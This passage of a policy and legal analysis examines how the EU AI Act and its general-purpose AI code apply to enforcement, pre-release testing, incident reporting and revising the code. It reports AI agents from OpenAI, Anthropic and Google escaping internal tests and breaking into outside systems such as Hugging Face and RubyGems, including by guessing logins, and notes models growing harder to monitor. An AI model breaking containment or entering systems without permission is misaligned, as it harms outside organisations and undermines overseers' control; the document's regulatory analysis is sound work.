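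The Court also held that the presumption of conformity attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality under the ordinary law of sale. The presumption helps a manufacturer accused of breaking the product law behind the standard, but it may not help one sued by a customer whose floor has cracked.

The second case, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), was about access to standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four standards. Three concerned chemicals in toys, and the fourth was a test for nickel released from coated objects. The Commission refused, to protect the standards organisation's copyright and income. The Court annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure,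 because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and check whether a product complies.

These rulings make it harder for the Commission to treat its check as a formality. In 2016 the Court relied on the Commission's control of the process to explain how a private text could be law. If officials checked only the paperwork, a committee made up largely of company engineers could in effect be making EU law. The Court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Commission's claim to the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with the substance of a draft. But neither ruling specifies how thorough the check must be, or makes the Commission liable for the damage if it cites a bad standard.

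### What a signatory can rely on

The general-purpose AI code has less legal weight than a standard. It resembles one in that the AI Office organised the work on it and the Act limits its content. But adherence to the code is only evidence of compliance and gives no presumption of conformity, so the Court would have less reason to treat the code as part of EU law.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued two weeks before it found the code adequate, describe the benefits of signing it. The Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way of showing compliance with that chapter's duties.

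A signatory may have another defence. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. A company that fully complied with a code the Commission had called adequate could reasonably argue that it was not negligent. The argument would be weaker if the company's staff had noticed a serious risk that the code missed and done nothing about it.

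Even a successful defence would protect the company only from the fine. The Commission could still use Article 93 to make the company reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

Other laws also apply. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points to the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether that argument should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape. The second approach seems better, because otherwise the company with the weakest containment could use the same excuse as the most careful one.

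### Companies outside the code

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Staying outside the code does not exempt any of these companies from the Act. In paragraph 95 of the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects non-signatories to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares them with an approved code. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

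Suppose a developer outside the code compares its own measures with the safety and security chapter. Part of the result might look like this:

| The code | The developer's measure | Gap | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators test the model before release, with some exceptions | A separate internal team tests it | No outside evaluator | The team is skilled and free to report bad results |
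| A first report within 5 days of a serious cybersecurity breach | The same | None | Staff can meet the deadline |
| A safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable | No margin, but new tests every week | A different method | Weekly tests would catch a dangerous change in time |
| A register of every copy of an unreleased model | None | Missing | Its other security measures achieve the same objective |

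A gap in the table is not necessarily a breach, because the Act allows other adequate means of compliance. A company with Meta's complaint can also use the table to list any measure it thinks goes beyond Article 55 and explain why the law does not require it. The AI Office then has to answer a specific argument.

This method is weak because it uses the code as the benchmark. A developer could match the code in every row and still fall short of Article 55, because the comparison omits whatever the code omits. On acceptable risk, for example, a developer would match the code by choosing its own threshold and justifying it. The AI Office should therefore also ask for a comparison with Article 55 itself, and test both comparisons, because the developer writes them.

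### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. A regulation on procedure followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission opens and closes proceedings, and how a company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings. A company under formal investigation can therefore argue its case before the Commission decides on a fine.

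The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 providers, according to Agence Europe. Soares lists security, independent external testing and monitoring after release among the topics. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports that companies with the most advanced models got extra questions about Article 55. He also gathered from the requests that the office expects providers that haven't signed the code to comply with its three chapters in another way.

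These were general checks, and a request is not evidence that anything is wrong. The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data. The code doesn't cover that duty, so an overdue summary would breach the Act rather than the code. Some of the missing summaries may not be overdue, since providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

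The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were more pointed. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control, how far people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

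In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January.

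The timing may cause the Commission some difficulty, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could impose fines. In the guidelines, the Commission says the duties applied throughout the first year, but it promises fines only for providers that are "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. A company could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for a failure that was over by then. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company's containment or risk assessment was still inadequate in August, so the question about changed practices is particularly useful.

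### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before a company places it on the market. On its own, this exclusion seems to cover an agent that escapes from an internal test. Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that experts disagree about how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company is only testing.

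The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main stage of training, until the model is retired. Article 55 supports this reading because it includes risks from development, a word that would add little if everything before release were exempt.

One way to reconcile the two articles is to exempt models that never reach the market but require a company that does sell a model to have managed its risks from the beginning. This fits the text fairly well, but nobody may know during a test whether the duty applies, because the company has not yet decided whether to release the model.

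The guidelines offer a partial way round this. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, including versions it makes after release. If the agents that escaped ran on a new version of a model already on sale, the Commission can argue that the model was on the market at the time. Its case is weaker if the provider trained the model from scratch and never released it.

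Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it probably doesn't help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent inside another company's network is outside a laboratory or simulation, but the companies had meant to keep their agents inside one.

The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the Court of Justice could reject it. Until the Court rules, revising the code cannot resolve this legal uncertainty.

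### The report OpenAI did not file

RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language, suspended new registrations for four days from 12 May 2026 and removed more than 500 malicious files. In September OpenAI confirmed that its AI systems had been responsible, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the systems had used the platform only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

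A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack but filed no formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Soares treats the RubyGems report as required by the Act.

The Commission's guidelines partly support her reading, because they count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", including cyberattacks, as reportable. But neither the guidelines nor the code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such a breach, defines "serious". The deadline also depends on when OpenAI learned what its agents had done, which outsiders don't know. If the incident was serious and OpenAI knew about it in time, the company failed to adhere to the code. Otherwise, the fault lies mostly in the vague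 wording of the Act and the code.

Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide what, when and how to report after an AI system breaks out. A clearer reporting threshold would take away some of that choice. For example, the AI Office could require a report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, regardless of the damage.

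### Who is at fault for the escapes?

The escapes are harder to classify because only the code's general commitments apply to containing agents during tests. The Commission would need to see each company's framework, its plan for the test and its records of what staff did. A company that ignored its own containment rules failed to adhere to the code, but if it followed sensible rules and the agents still got out, the code probably requires too little.

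Soares reports a third case. In September, Google, which is also a signatory, disclosed that one of its Gemini models had got into three companies' real systems by guessing login details during a cybersecurity test. The three signatories could all have been careless, but the same kind of failure at all three makes it more likely that the code does not require enough containment.

The Commission also has a stake in the answer. If it finds that OpenAI and Anthropic followed the code and still breached Article 55, it has to explain why it called the code adequate in its 2025 opinion. If it finds that they broke the code, that opinion stands. Officials may judge this fairly, but someone without a stake in the 2025 opinion, such as the Scientific Panel, should also examine the evidence.

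| Event | Where the gap seems to be | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue summaries of training data | Compliance with the Act | The code does not cover this duty |
| No formal report on RubyGems | Law and code, possibly adherence | Neither text defines a serious breach |
| Agents that escaped from tests | Code, possibly adherence | No specific rule on containing agents |
| Dispute over tests before release | Law | Articles 2 and 55 are hard to reconcile |
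| Models that are harder to monitor | Code and current science | The code treats insight into a model's reasoning as an emerging safeguard |

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned Soares that taking a model off the market may achieve little, because a company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He wants regulators to check whether companies follow the code and to specify what they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a safety problem is solved. Cutting off access is sensible for an agent under test, and narrow enough for an auditor to check.

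### Ways to correct a mistake

The Commission can correct some of these problems with guidance. It has promised to review its guidelines as soon as practical experience, including enforcement and Court of Justice rulings, makes this necessary. It could define a serious breach within months, without asking companies to sign anything. But guidance can only interpret a duty, and a company could challenge guidance that seemed to create a new one.

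Adding new commitments requires revising the code. The AI Office plans a review at least every two years, and Article 56 allows it to encourage one sooner, so it does not have to wait until summer 2027 to add a rule on containment. The Commission would then have to assess the revised text.

A revised code is still voluntary, so a company that dislikes a stricter version can presumably refuse to sign it. The gap analysis in paragraph 95 makes refusal less attractive. If the new code required companies to test hacking agents on networks with no route to the internet, for example, a company that refused to sign would still have to explain to the AI Office what it did instead and why that was as safe.

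Withdrawing approval is less straightforward. The Commission can withdraw its reference to a standard after a formal objection, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority recognises codes for only three years at a time. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives, but seems to have no procedure for withdrawing a finding of adequacy. Since the finding is only an opinion, the Commission could presumably publish a less favourable one. It would have to give signatories time to adjust, and would find it hard to fine them for relying on the earlier opinion.

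An expiry date would have made this easier. The Commission would have had to decide regularly whether the code was still good enough, and refusing to renew it would not have looked like admitting that the first decision was wrong.

Binding rules could eventually replace the code. In the guidelines, the Commission calls the code a temporary tool until harmonised standards are ready. It adds that it may adopt common specifications itself if it requests standards and they are late or unsatisfactory. It has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It is unclear whether the Commission could still impose common rules under Article 56 if it accepted a code and later changed its mind.

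Settling the dispute over testing requires a ruling from the EU's courts or an amendment to the Act. A fine may be the quickest way to get a ruling, because a company can challenge a fine in court, whereas the 2025 opinion is hard to challenge. The judges might then have to decide whether the Act covered the test and whether a company that had followed an approved code could be negligent. A ruling would probably take several years, and the companies will run many more tests in the meantime.
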